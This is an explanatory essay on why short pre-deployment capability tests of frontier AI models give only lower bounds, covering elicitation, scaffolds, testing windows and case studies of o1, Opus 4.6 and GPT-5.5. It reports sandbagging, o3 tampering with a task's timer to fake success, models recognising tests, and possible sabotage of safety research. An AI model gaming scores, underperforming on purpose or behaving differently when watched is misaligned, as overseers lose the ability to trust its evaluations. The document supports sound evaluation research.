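# How short pre-deployment assessments can understate what AI models can do

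## What a capability test shows and what it leaves out

A pre-deployment capability assessment is a set of tests that an AI developer runs on a new model before releasing it, to find out whether it can do things that would be dangerous if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. The tests usually cover help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the automation of AI research. Testers often have only days or a few weeks, with simple tools and few staff. A model that fails their tests may succeed later, once users have had months to find better ways of running it, in which case the assessment understated what the model could do.

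The developer does most of the testing, and outside bodies do some. METR, a nonprofit, tests how well the most capable models work without human help, sometimes in partnership with developers, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The British government has its own testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to bring in independent evaluators. Developers are exempt if the new model closely resembles one that already counts as safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

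Decisions about release and safeguards rest on the test results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas of risk. Staff report the test results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. If the model scores below the marks that staff set in advance for the automated tests, the group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend nothing further.

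Anthropic once tied tests to decisions in a similar way. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its ordinary protections if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy had also committed the company, from the first version, to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time, and such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is looser. Test results go into periodic Risk Reports alongside evidence about safeguards, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer judge all of it together.

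### One agent test, step by step

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes four kinds of test: multiple-choice questions, open questions marked by a human, trials of how much better people do at a hard task with the model's help, and agent tests, in which the model carries out a task itself. All four use stand-ins for the real danger. Testers can't ethically check whether an amateur with a chatbot can build a bioweapon, so they check whether the model can help with an exam on the process.

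Agent tests leave the most room for error because they have the most parts. In a common type of hacking test, the testers set up a small web server with a known flaw on an isolated machine and hide a string of characters in a file that only an intruder could read. The model must break in and report the string.

A language model only produces text, so the testers surround it with a scaffold, software that turns the text into actions. The scaffold sends the model its instructions and a list of tools. The model writes a command, such as one to scan the server. The scaffold runs it, adds the output to the transcript and sends the transcript back so the model can write its next command. This repeats until the model submits an answer. On a long task, the transcript grows longer than the model can take in at once. A good scaffold then condenses the earlier part, while a crude one cuts it off, sometimes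 along with the instructions.

Every turn of the loop uses tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. Testers cap the total, partly to control costs. An attempt that reaches this cap, called the token budget, ends and counts as a failure, even if the model needed only one more command to find the string. UK AISI has since measured how much the result changes with a larger budget.

Because a model's output is partly random, two attempts at the same task can go quite differently, so testers make several. They can then report the average success rate or the share of tasks the model solved at least once in k attempts, which is usually called pass@k. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, records pass@5 results among the weapons-related tests. The same transcripts can give a low average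 and a high pass@5.

### Elicitation, and why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques: prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line or internet access, generating several answers and keeping the best, agent scaffolds, and setups where several copies of the model criticise one another. Fine-tuning, which is further training on similar tasks, is another technique. UK AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

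Under-elicitation occurs when the testers' set-up brings out less of a model's capability than real users, attackers or the model itself could. A model is sandbagging when it underperforms on purpose, for instance because it has recognised that it is being tested and a low score would make it look safe.

Let S(m, e) be the score that model m gets when testers apply effort e, which includes the prompts, tools, scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and any further training. A claim that reports the score without e means little. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, calls such a claim "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

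Next, write B for a stated budget: the money, time, skill, computing and access that some person or group could bring to bear. The best score that anyone could reach within that budget is

C_B(m) = the largest S(m, e) for any effort e within B.

As long as the testers' own effort falls within B, it follows that

S(m, e) ≤ C_B(m).

A model's score on a capability test is a lower bound on its capability, unless luck in a small test or cheating has inflated it. Cheating includes cases where the model has seen the solution in training or finds a way to fool the scorer. The elicitation gap is the difference between the model's capability and its score.

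Suppose that danger begins at a score of T. If testers reach T, they have their answer, because C_B(m) must be at least as high. If they fall short of T, C_B(m) could still lie on either side of it. A claim of safety is a claim that C_B(m) is below T, which is an upper bound, and to get there from a low score the testers need a further premise: that the elicitation gap is smaller than the distance between their score and T. The score itself contains no information about the gap. (Some developers add a safety margin to cover it, which only moves the question to how large the margin should be.)

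The people who run these tests widely accept these limits. OpenAI's framework describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", on what may emerge in real use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says more broadly that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Giving models more compute does not remove the problem either. In the experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), models had larger token budgets and could resubmit their answers. The researchers still presented the results as a conservative lower bound, because they had used one simple scaffold and left out more elaborate search methods.

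A company can decide to act solely because it cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do. In August 2026, after a few days of testing Astra, then an unreleased model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out hacking ability at the Critical level, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The testers no longer had grounds to say that Astra was below the threshold, though they had not shown that it was above it. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of those workloads were still on hold.

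### Whose effort counts

The question "what is the most this model can do?" has no definite answer unless the budget B is stated, because enough fine-tuning can teach a model skills it did not have, and at some point the tester is building a new model. B therefore has to be the budget of a particular person or group.

Google DeepMind's researchers want tests to estimate the score a model could reach with enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". One reason is that people keep discovering new enhancement techniques after release, and a developer that made little effort beforehand may learn from such a discovery that it released the model without sufficient safeguards. Another is that someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can cheaply fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests. Testers who want an upper bound on risk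 should therefore use a version that does not refuse.

The same researchers acknowledge that the standard sets no clear stopping point for testers, because there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance. They consider a rule requiring testers to put in more quality-weighted effort than a threat actor would, but judge it probably too conservative to be a good use of resources. They describe how much elicitation is appropriate as "an open question".

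"A motivated bad actor" also leaves B rather vague. The phrase covers both a state hacking unit and a student with a chatbot subscription, and UK AISI points out that malicious actors differ widely in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing. The EU code requires signatories to match the elicitation capabilities of the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", and also the tools and scaffolds they expect people to use with the model, but it gives no figure for either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a grading exercise, gave one developer's framework 75% on this criterion. The framework linked elicitation effort to attackers' resources, but the graders found no detail on what those resources were or how much computing the developer would use for fine-tuning.

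A test can miss a capability if it allows too few attempts. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts, each independent of the others, testers who make ten attempts have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing only failures, and may well record a score of zero. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has only about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of failing every time, and so has a more than 99% chance of getting in at least once.

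Ten straight failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten runs in about 6% of such tests. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, testers need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. More runs would only give them a better estimate of that 5% success rate per attempt. An attacker who can make a hundred attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and testers can measure that chance by scoring the best of a hundred attempts.

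The example somewhat overstates the attacker's chances. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that lacks some necessary fact will fail every time. The attacker also has to recognise the success among the failures, which is easy with a break-in but hard with a recipe for a pathogen, and failed attempts may set off alarms. But release can multiply the number of attempts by far more than ten. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) considers a model that gives only safe answers in a small trial and then reveals dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. The paper estimates the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, then extrapolates from the largest of those probabilities. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times more queries than the test had used.

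### Sorting failures

If testers can't try every effort within B, they need a way to judge from the failures they see how much a better set-up would raise the score. In March 2024, METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do with a plausible amount of enhancement, without carrying out all of that enhancement first. Testers begin with basic fine-tuning and the best tools available. Then they run the model on practice tasks, read what went wrong, and sort the failures into three groups.

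Spurious failures have easily fixed causes unrelated to ability. For example, the scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits its answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. A fix for one task works on practically all the others. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept or cannot use information from earlier in a long task. METR's third group, trade-offs, covers failures that a tester could easily correct in one task, but with a fix that might worsen performance on others. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would make it do worse on tasks that need care.

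How testers classify a failure determines how it affects the final score, which comes from a separate set of test tasks. They must correct every spurious failure on the test tasks by repairing the fault and rerunning the task, patching the run and continuing, or counting it as a success. For real failures, they make a good-faith effort to fix them on the practice tasks and accept any that remain in the test. They may treat trade-offs like either spurious or real failures.

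METR adds some warning signs that a test may be flawed. If the model does badly even on easy tasks, the elicitation is probably at fault. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 in six runs of one task suggest that something is broken or ambiguous. At the end, the testers write down why each unsuccessful run failed and state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to prove them wrong.

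This advice is sensible, but METR acknowledged that it had not yet run a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that the three groups behave as described. It called the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The weak point is the definition of a "real" failure, which includes failures that a more sophisticated scaffold would fix if building that scaffold would take a lot of labour. Whether a failure has an "obvious fix" therefore depends partly on how long someone has looked for one. Reading transcripts, repairing faults and rerunning tasks all take staff time, so testers on a tight deadline are likely to cut this work, and any failures they have not had time to diagnose stay in the score.

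### When a score can bound risk

Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), they argue that more thorough testing of the present kind can never establish an upper bound on what a model can do. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a model's best performance, so failing to find a capability is not strong evidence that the model lacks it. A model that is partly competent at each component of a dangerous task might even learn the missing skill while working, from the material available to it.

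On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data into a section of memory than the section can hold. A project named Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software and tools built around a model, and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

That large gap is between a weak set-up and a good one, so it does not show that every careful test misses a further jump of the same size. People did use low scores on very hard tasks as rough upper bounds, which was reasonable when models failed by a wide margin whatever anyone tried. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how this stopped working by early 2026, as the leading models came to pass nearly all the available tasks. Barnett and Thiergart's argument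 was always logically correct, but it matters more now that models no longer fail by such wide margins.

One reply, part of which the two authors make themselves, is that testers assessing misuse do not need to know the most a model could ever do. They need an upper bound on C_B(m), where B is the attackers' budget. Testers can also exceed that budget. A developer can use a version of the model without safety training, or fine-tune it for the dangerous task, while outsiders can do neither. If the testers' effort is at least as effective as anything within B, the inequality reverses, so S(m, e) is at least C_B(m) and a low score is an upper bound on what attackers can get out of the model.

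Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but deny that current evaluations achieve it. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state with specialised staff, and that testers lose their advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. They also say the principle doesn't cover risks from a model acting on its own. Those risks depend on the model's own effort, and a misaligned model (one whose aims conflict with its developers') might use abilities that no tester had found.

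In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, turns the same division into a procedure. It defines a capability evaluation as a test meant to set an upper limit on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The developer chooses the measure of risk, builds a stand-in task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates from that performance to the risk.

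The elicitation step has to bound, among other things, what the model might do unprompted because something in real use triggers behaviour that the tests did not. To do this, the developer must show that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging, or that training has removed the tendency. Redwood Research finds this difficult to show in general, since human trainers may not recognise a weak effort at a task the model does better than they do.

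A capability test can also set an upper bound on what a human adversary could get from the model, which is fairly straightforward to assess. A red team, a group of testers, plays the attacker, and the bound holds if the team is more capable than the people it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists, whom they probably outnumber and exceed in skill. No red team is more capable than everyone who experiments with AI models in public, but terrorists would mostly have to rely on what those people publish, which the red team can read too. A developer can therefore repeat the tests as methods improve, provided that it still controls the weights and can respond to a worse result.

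A capability test does not set an upper bound on misuse, because the people who later misuse the model may be more numerous or more skilled than the testers, have more time, or use a different version of the model. A few testers with a few weeks of access might approximate a lone attacker of modest skill, but they are a poor substitute for everyone who will use the model in the year after its release.

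## How much time and staff outside assessors have had

A few weeks of access would be generous for a recent release. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, according to OpenAI's system card for that model (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards). A year later, UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days, as it reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). METR had longer with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release.

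*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen, lists the figures that developers and assessors had published up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 researched the list. Chen spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to check the original documents. Those documents contain the same figures for GPT-4.5, for Claude Opus 4.6 at UK AISI, for o3 and o4-mini (in OpenAI's system card) and for GPT-5.5, which the biosecurity group SecureBio tested. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Where the table names only Chen, the figure comes from a system card or METR report as quoted in his list. CAISI is the American government's counterpart to UK AISI.

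| Model | Released | Outside assessor | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Chen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | Chen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks by METR's count | OpenAI; Chen |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with access from four weeks before release | Chen; METR |
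| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Chen |
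| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | SecureBio |

Some of these figures count days of access and others count days of work, which may explain why OpenAI gives 15 days for o3 and METR gives three weeks. Access usually lasts longer than testing, because results have to reach the developer before launch to make any difference. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 (a version of the model saved at some point in its training) on 10 July 2025. It shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release, so four weeks of access allowed about three weeks of work.

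Weekends reduce assessors' working time further. SecureBio's eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026, included only six weekdays. So did UK AISI's eight days on Claude Opus 4.5, if they ran without a break from 13 November. The drop from eight days to three for the next Opus model therefore cut working time by closer to half.

Chen's list omits the many assessments whose length nobody published, so it can't be used to calculate an industry average. It also doesn't show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week for o1-preview and GPT-4.5 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

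A short window does not prove that a score was too low. METR placed GPT-4.5 between two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which matched the benchmark results OpenAI had shared with it. OpenAI had run its own tests throughout training and did not consider GPT-4.5 a frontier model. A week may well have been enough for METR to get roughly the right answer. But the agreement is only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI described its own results as lower bounds and both sets of testers could have missed the same thing.

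### The Financial Times report of April 2025

A public dispute about testing time began on 11 April 2025 with the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. Citing eight people familiar with the matter, the newspaper reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess its models, whereas GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, according to an Investing.com summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the change reckless and said "this is when we should be more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

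The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* repeats two more specific complaints from the report. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but had run them only on older, less capable models. These tests require custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts. Testers were also working on checkpoints that OpenAI was still developing, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

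OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no common standard required fine-tuning. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story a week later, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

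The reply about automation is partly right, because once a team has built a set of automatically marked questions, running it on a new model takes little staff time. But automation helps much less with elicitation, where someone has to work out why the model failed and try something else. According to The Decoder, OpenAI defended the shorter testing period and did not deny it.

The contrast between six months and a few days probably overstates how much access time fell for any one tester. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release, according to Chen, but did not state how long each of them had access. City AM says some testers got "less than a week", but METR had 15 days with o3, so not every tester had so little time.

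METR said it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, and that it expected higher scores with more elicitation effort, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR did not mean that it had less time than for o1, according to a correction reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*. The o3 assessment is therefore evidence that the testing window was short, but not that windows were shrinking.

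### What has to fit into the window

Assessors have to spend part of the window connecting their software to the model and learning how to run it properly before they can start testing. When METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Without the guide, the assessors would have had to work out the set-up themselves.

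Technical problems can also limit testing. METR studied models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen and found that most would gain little from a larger token budget. The exception was Qwen2.5-72B, but METR had trouble giving it more tokens because the service it used to reach the model was unreliable.

Assessors then need to adapt the scaffold, because one that suits one model may suit the next badly, for instance if the new model expects tools to work differently. In its seven days with GPT-4.5, METR ran what OpenAI's system card calls "quick experiments", using a scaffold that METR had optimised for o1. These experiments couldn't show whether GPT-4.5 would have scored differently with a scaffold built for it.

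Running the tasks is the easiest part of an assessment to speed up, because many copies of a model can work at once. Reading the transcripts afterwards is slower. SecureBio's reviewers saw GPT-5.5 reason well about biology and then make simple errors with its tools, such as submitting a Python program with faulty indentation. Under METR's guidelines, such an error may count as a spurious failure.

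Refusals were a larger problem for SecureBio. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block biological content before it reaches the user, but the model itself still declined many requests. It partly or completely refused 23% of the time in a test on designing DNA fragments that would evade DNA suppliers' screening. In a set of protein-design tasks, SecureBio got so few answers without a refusal that it had difficulty drawing conclusions. A version trained not to refuse would have helped more than extra days with the same checkpoint.

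Reading transcripts can also reveal scores that are too high. On one of METR's tasks, o3 had to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 attempts, it successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer so that its program appeared to take almost no time. METR scored successful cheating as zero when it calculated the model's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. An assessor who relies on automatic scoring without reading the transcripts will count such attempts as successes.

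Charnock and colleagues conclude that assessors with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. Such assessors usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the model or rerun tests that failed. Most of these steps would reveal under-elicitation. The argument is plausible and fits METR's remarks on o3, but it rests on assessors' reports and general reasoning. Charnock and colleagues did not compare the scores the same assessors got with one week and then with six.

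Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. SecureBio received two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 within its eight days and ran its four question-and-answer tests only on the later one. Reusing results from an earlier checkpoint is risky, because versions of the same model can differ. Anthropic found that some checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 did better on tests related to weapons and others on hacking or autonomous work. In its own assessment, Anthropic counted the best score from any checkpoint, which an outside assessor with only one checkpoint can't do.

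A longer window would make this problem worse in one respect. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most assessments, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a good deal in that time. If assessors start early, they may test a model too different from the released one. If they wait for the final version, the developer has to delay releasing a finished product and provide staff to oversee the work for longer.

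Assessors' last task is to write up their findings, and the developer may have to approve the text. METR reviewed the methods of OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish (METR, 2025). Its nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Assessors who want to publish on launch day have to finish early enough for that review. The developer also gets a say in how assessors describe the limits of their work, including a lack of time.

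### Claude Opus 4.6

UK AISI used its three working days to test only whether an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research if Anthropic used it internally. It found no sabotage. The model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with about 60% for two earlier Claude models. The institute said that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research very rarely or wait until it was confident of not being caught. It later reported that its findings appeared to hold for the final model.

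A team can do that much in three days if it arrives with its tests already built. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and hidden aims, found that its existing tests were not good enough. Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another the following Monday. In preliminary testing, Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence, since a model could behave well only because it recognises a test.

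Apollo judged that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. The summary it wrote with Anthropic states that Apollo's testing "should not provide evidence for or against" the model's alignment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, ten days after Apollo received the second checkpoint. Apollo's testing time was shorter than that, according to Chen.

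In UK AISI's tests, the model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for its predecessors. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either predecessor. The model can recognize a test without mentioning it, which partly explains the apparent conflict with Apollo's results. The two assessors also used different scenarios, which may explain the rest.

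Apollo was right to publish no verdict. The model kept mentioning tests, so Apollo could tell that its results were uninformative. Capability assessors rarely get such a clear signal, because a low score caused by a poor scaffold looks like any other low score.

Anthropic's own staff found a large elicitation gap in the same model. In one automated test of writing fast low-level programs for AI chips, Claude Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. The result was relevant to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model's scores had roughly reached the level where Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out, so the company relied mainly on staff judgement. None of the 16 employees it surveyed believed the model could replace such a researcher with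 current or near-future scaffolds, but some thought it might already be close if someone built sufficiently powerful ones.

Anthropic's own staff also worked "under time pressure", and they used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. A misaligned model could have distorted its own results while doing this work. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it had found no sign of dangerous aims in the model. But it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

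### How many people do the work

The length of an assessment in days means little without the number of people who worked on it, which assessors seldom publish. SecureBio did publish it for at least the conversational part of its GPT-5.5 assessment. Three experts with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in total questioning the two checkpoints by hand, or roughly one working day each within an eight-day window.

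In those hours, SecureBio looked at what the model knew and how readily it answered dangerous questions. The assessors found that harmless-sounding explanations sometimes weakened the model's refusals. SecureBio did not focus on a concerted attempt to break the safeguards, so it left open whether a highly motivated user could get around them.

Some assessments have involved larger teams. According to Chen, more than 70 experts took part when Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so not an independent assessor. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though developers have given it access and free tokens. Not taking payment protects METR's independence, but it also means that a developer who wants a more thorough test can't pay METR to put more people on it.

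Charnock and colleagues assume that an assessor's staffing stays the same however long the window is, so a longer window brings more hours of expert work. METR's study of the DeepSeek and Qwen models suggests that more time won't always bring more work. METR ran the study without the developers' involvement, so no launch date limited its access. It still spent only about one workday per model on elicitation, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and acknowledged that other scaffolds might have drawn out much more capability.

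## OpenAI's o1-preview: six days of testing in 2024

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller, faster model called o1-mini. They were its first reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. METR's usual scaffold suited them badly, and METR had little time to find a better one.

According to OpenAI's system card for the o1 models (OpenAI, 2024), METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the release. METR had two weeks with the o1 models, but only six days, including a weekend, with o1-preview itself.

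### The tasks and the scores

METR ran the models as agents on two sets of tasks. The general set covered hacking, AI research, software engineering and the skills a model would need to copy itself and survive on its own. METR reused 76 of these tasks the following year, and its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) explains that they are all easier than the dangerous activities they stand in for, so a model that fails them probably can't carry out those activities either. This inference holds only if the model fails because it lacks the ability.

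The other set had seven hard problems from AI research. In each, the agent tries to improve a number, such as the speed of a program, and METR compares the result with what human experts achieved. Many problems have a twist so that a memorised solution won't work. One is to build a language model without division or exponentiation, according to the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*.

With METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview scored below models that were already public. It struggled to use its tools and to respond properly when a command produced an unexpected result. But it seemed better than the public models at writing code in one go, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections.

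METR then adapted the scaffold to these strengths. It used the o1 models to generate advice for other models and had the agent choose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview did about as well on the general tasks as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested. On the research problems, the adapted agent made real progress on two of the seven and performed somewhat worse than the best public model, though problems with the speed of OpenAI's service made that comparison imprecise.

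METR concluded that neither model was more capable than the best public model, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated both models low risk for hacking and autonomy, drawing on OpenAI's own tests in those areas.

### Why METR stated no upper bound

METR gave three reasons why its tests might have understated what the models could do. The models reasoned and planned well, which did not fit their poor scores as agents. A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, so more work might raise it again. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and only a small proportion seemed to reflect a fundamental limitation of o1-preview. METR expected better results from more computing power per task or a little fine-tuning.

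In METR's work on the o1 models, about 70% of the observed failures counted as spurious, meaning their causes were unrelated to ability. Such failures can hide much of what a model can do. Suppose an agent knows exactly how to carry out a break-in that takes 40 commands, but has a 5% chance of garbling each command and never recovers if it does. It will succeed in about 13% of attempts (0.95^40). Another agent that never garbles a command but works out how to break in only 13% of the time will get the same score. Fixing the command format would raise the first agent's score to 100% and leave the second's unchanged. Testers would have to read the transcripts to tell the two agents apart.

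METR defined "spurious" broadly, so the 70% of failures it put in that category were not necessarily all close to being successes. One of its researchers estimated, from experiments with earlier models, that a small amount of effort would fix about half of such failures. A repaired run can also fail later for a real reason. If a model passes 30% of its runs and 70% of its failures are spurious, repairing half of those spurious failures would raise its score to at most about 55%, and repairing all of them would raise it to at most 79%. That range is too wide to set an upper bound from the original 30%.

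METR later published a breakdown of failures for the full o1 model. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, sorted 32 failed runs by cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeated an action that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Mistake in mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
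| Other | 1 | 1 |

Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. METR's 2024 guidelines classify a failure as spurious if the model gives up with plenty of its token budget left. They classify abandoning one approach too easily as a trade-off, because a model that never changes course also wastes its budget. Some of these 16 runs were therefore probably easy to fix and others not. The comparison with GPT-4 also needs care, because o1 succeeded at more tasks and its failures came from harder ones.

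In the METR talk, someone asked how METR could be confident that a model wasn't below a danger threshold only because of weak elicitation. The speaker answered, "Basically we can't," but was much more worried about some failures than others. A model that submits its answer absurdly early is easy to spot in a transcript, and METR's priority was to stop such errors from making a score meaningless. If a higher score would take a research team or an unusually good idea, METR would have to accept not finding it. The need for that much skilled work would also hold back a terrorist group that had stolen the model.

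This is a reasonable way to divide scarce staff time, but it didn't make the o1-preview result reliable, because METR ran out of time while easily spotted failures were still common.

### The full o1 model

OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024. METR also tested an earlier checkpoint of this model, but not the released version or its more expensive variant, o1-pro. UK AISI and CAISI (then called US AISI) tested a pre-release version as well.

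US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had a problem similar to METR's. Their version of o1 made errors when calling tools and formatting its output. Staff ran practice tasks, read the results, and changed the prompts and test environments. When they ran the full tests and found that some faults remained, they went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. They also gave the agent simple ways to recover from errors. Even so, they warned that a version of o1 better optimised for tools might do better on many of the tests.

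The American institute used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from public hacking competitions. o1 solved 45% of them at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for both o1-preview and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. o1 was the only model to solve three of the challenges, all in cryptography. It solved one of them in all ten attempts and another only once.

Each attempt ended after 100 messages. As the number of messages rose, o1 kept solving more challenges after the other models had largely levelled off. A higher limit might therefore have raised its score more than theirs.

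On UK AISI's own 47 challenges, o1 did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It solved 79% of those at the easiest level, against 90% for the October version of Sonnet, a difference within the margin of error. o1 failed one challenge at that level in all ten attempts, although two versions of Sonnet each solved it once in ten. UK AISI had tried only one type of agent and said that time constraints prevented it from assessing the "ceiling of capabilities" for o1.

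The institutes called their findings preliminary and partial, and warned readers not to treat them as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release. They had spent much less on running the model than it would cost to hire a person for the same tasks, which may have made the model look weaker relative to people than it was. Their error bars covered the randomness of the model's output and the choice of tasks, but not the design of the agent. If a result is given as "45%, plus or minus 8", a better agent could still score above 53%.

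### A scaffold that rates its own options

By February 2025, METR was using a scaffold called Triframe, which also chooses among options at each step. It first has the model write a plan. The model then proposes three commands based on the plan and three that ignore it, so that a bad plan doesn't affect every option. The model rates each of the six commands twice on a scale from −2 to 2. The scaffold runs the command with the highest average rating and repeats the process.

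Rating options can help a model that judges commands better than it writes them, because a garbled or pointless command now runs only if it is rated above five others. However, the model does far more work for each command that the scaffold runs.

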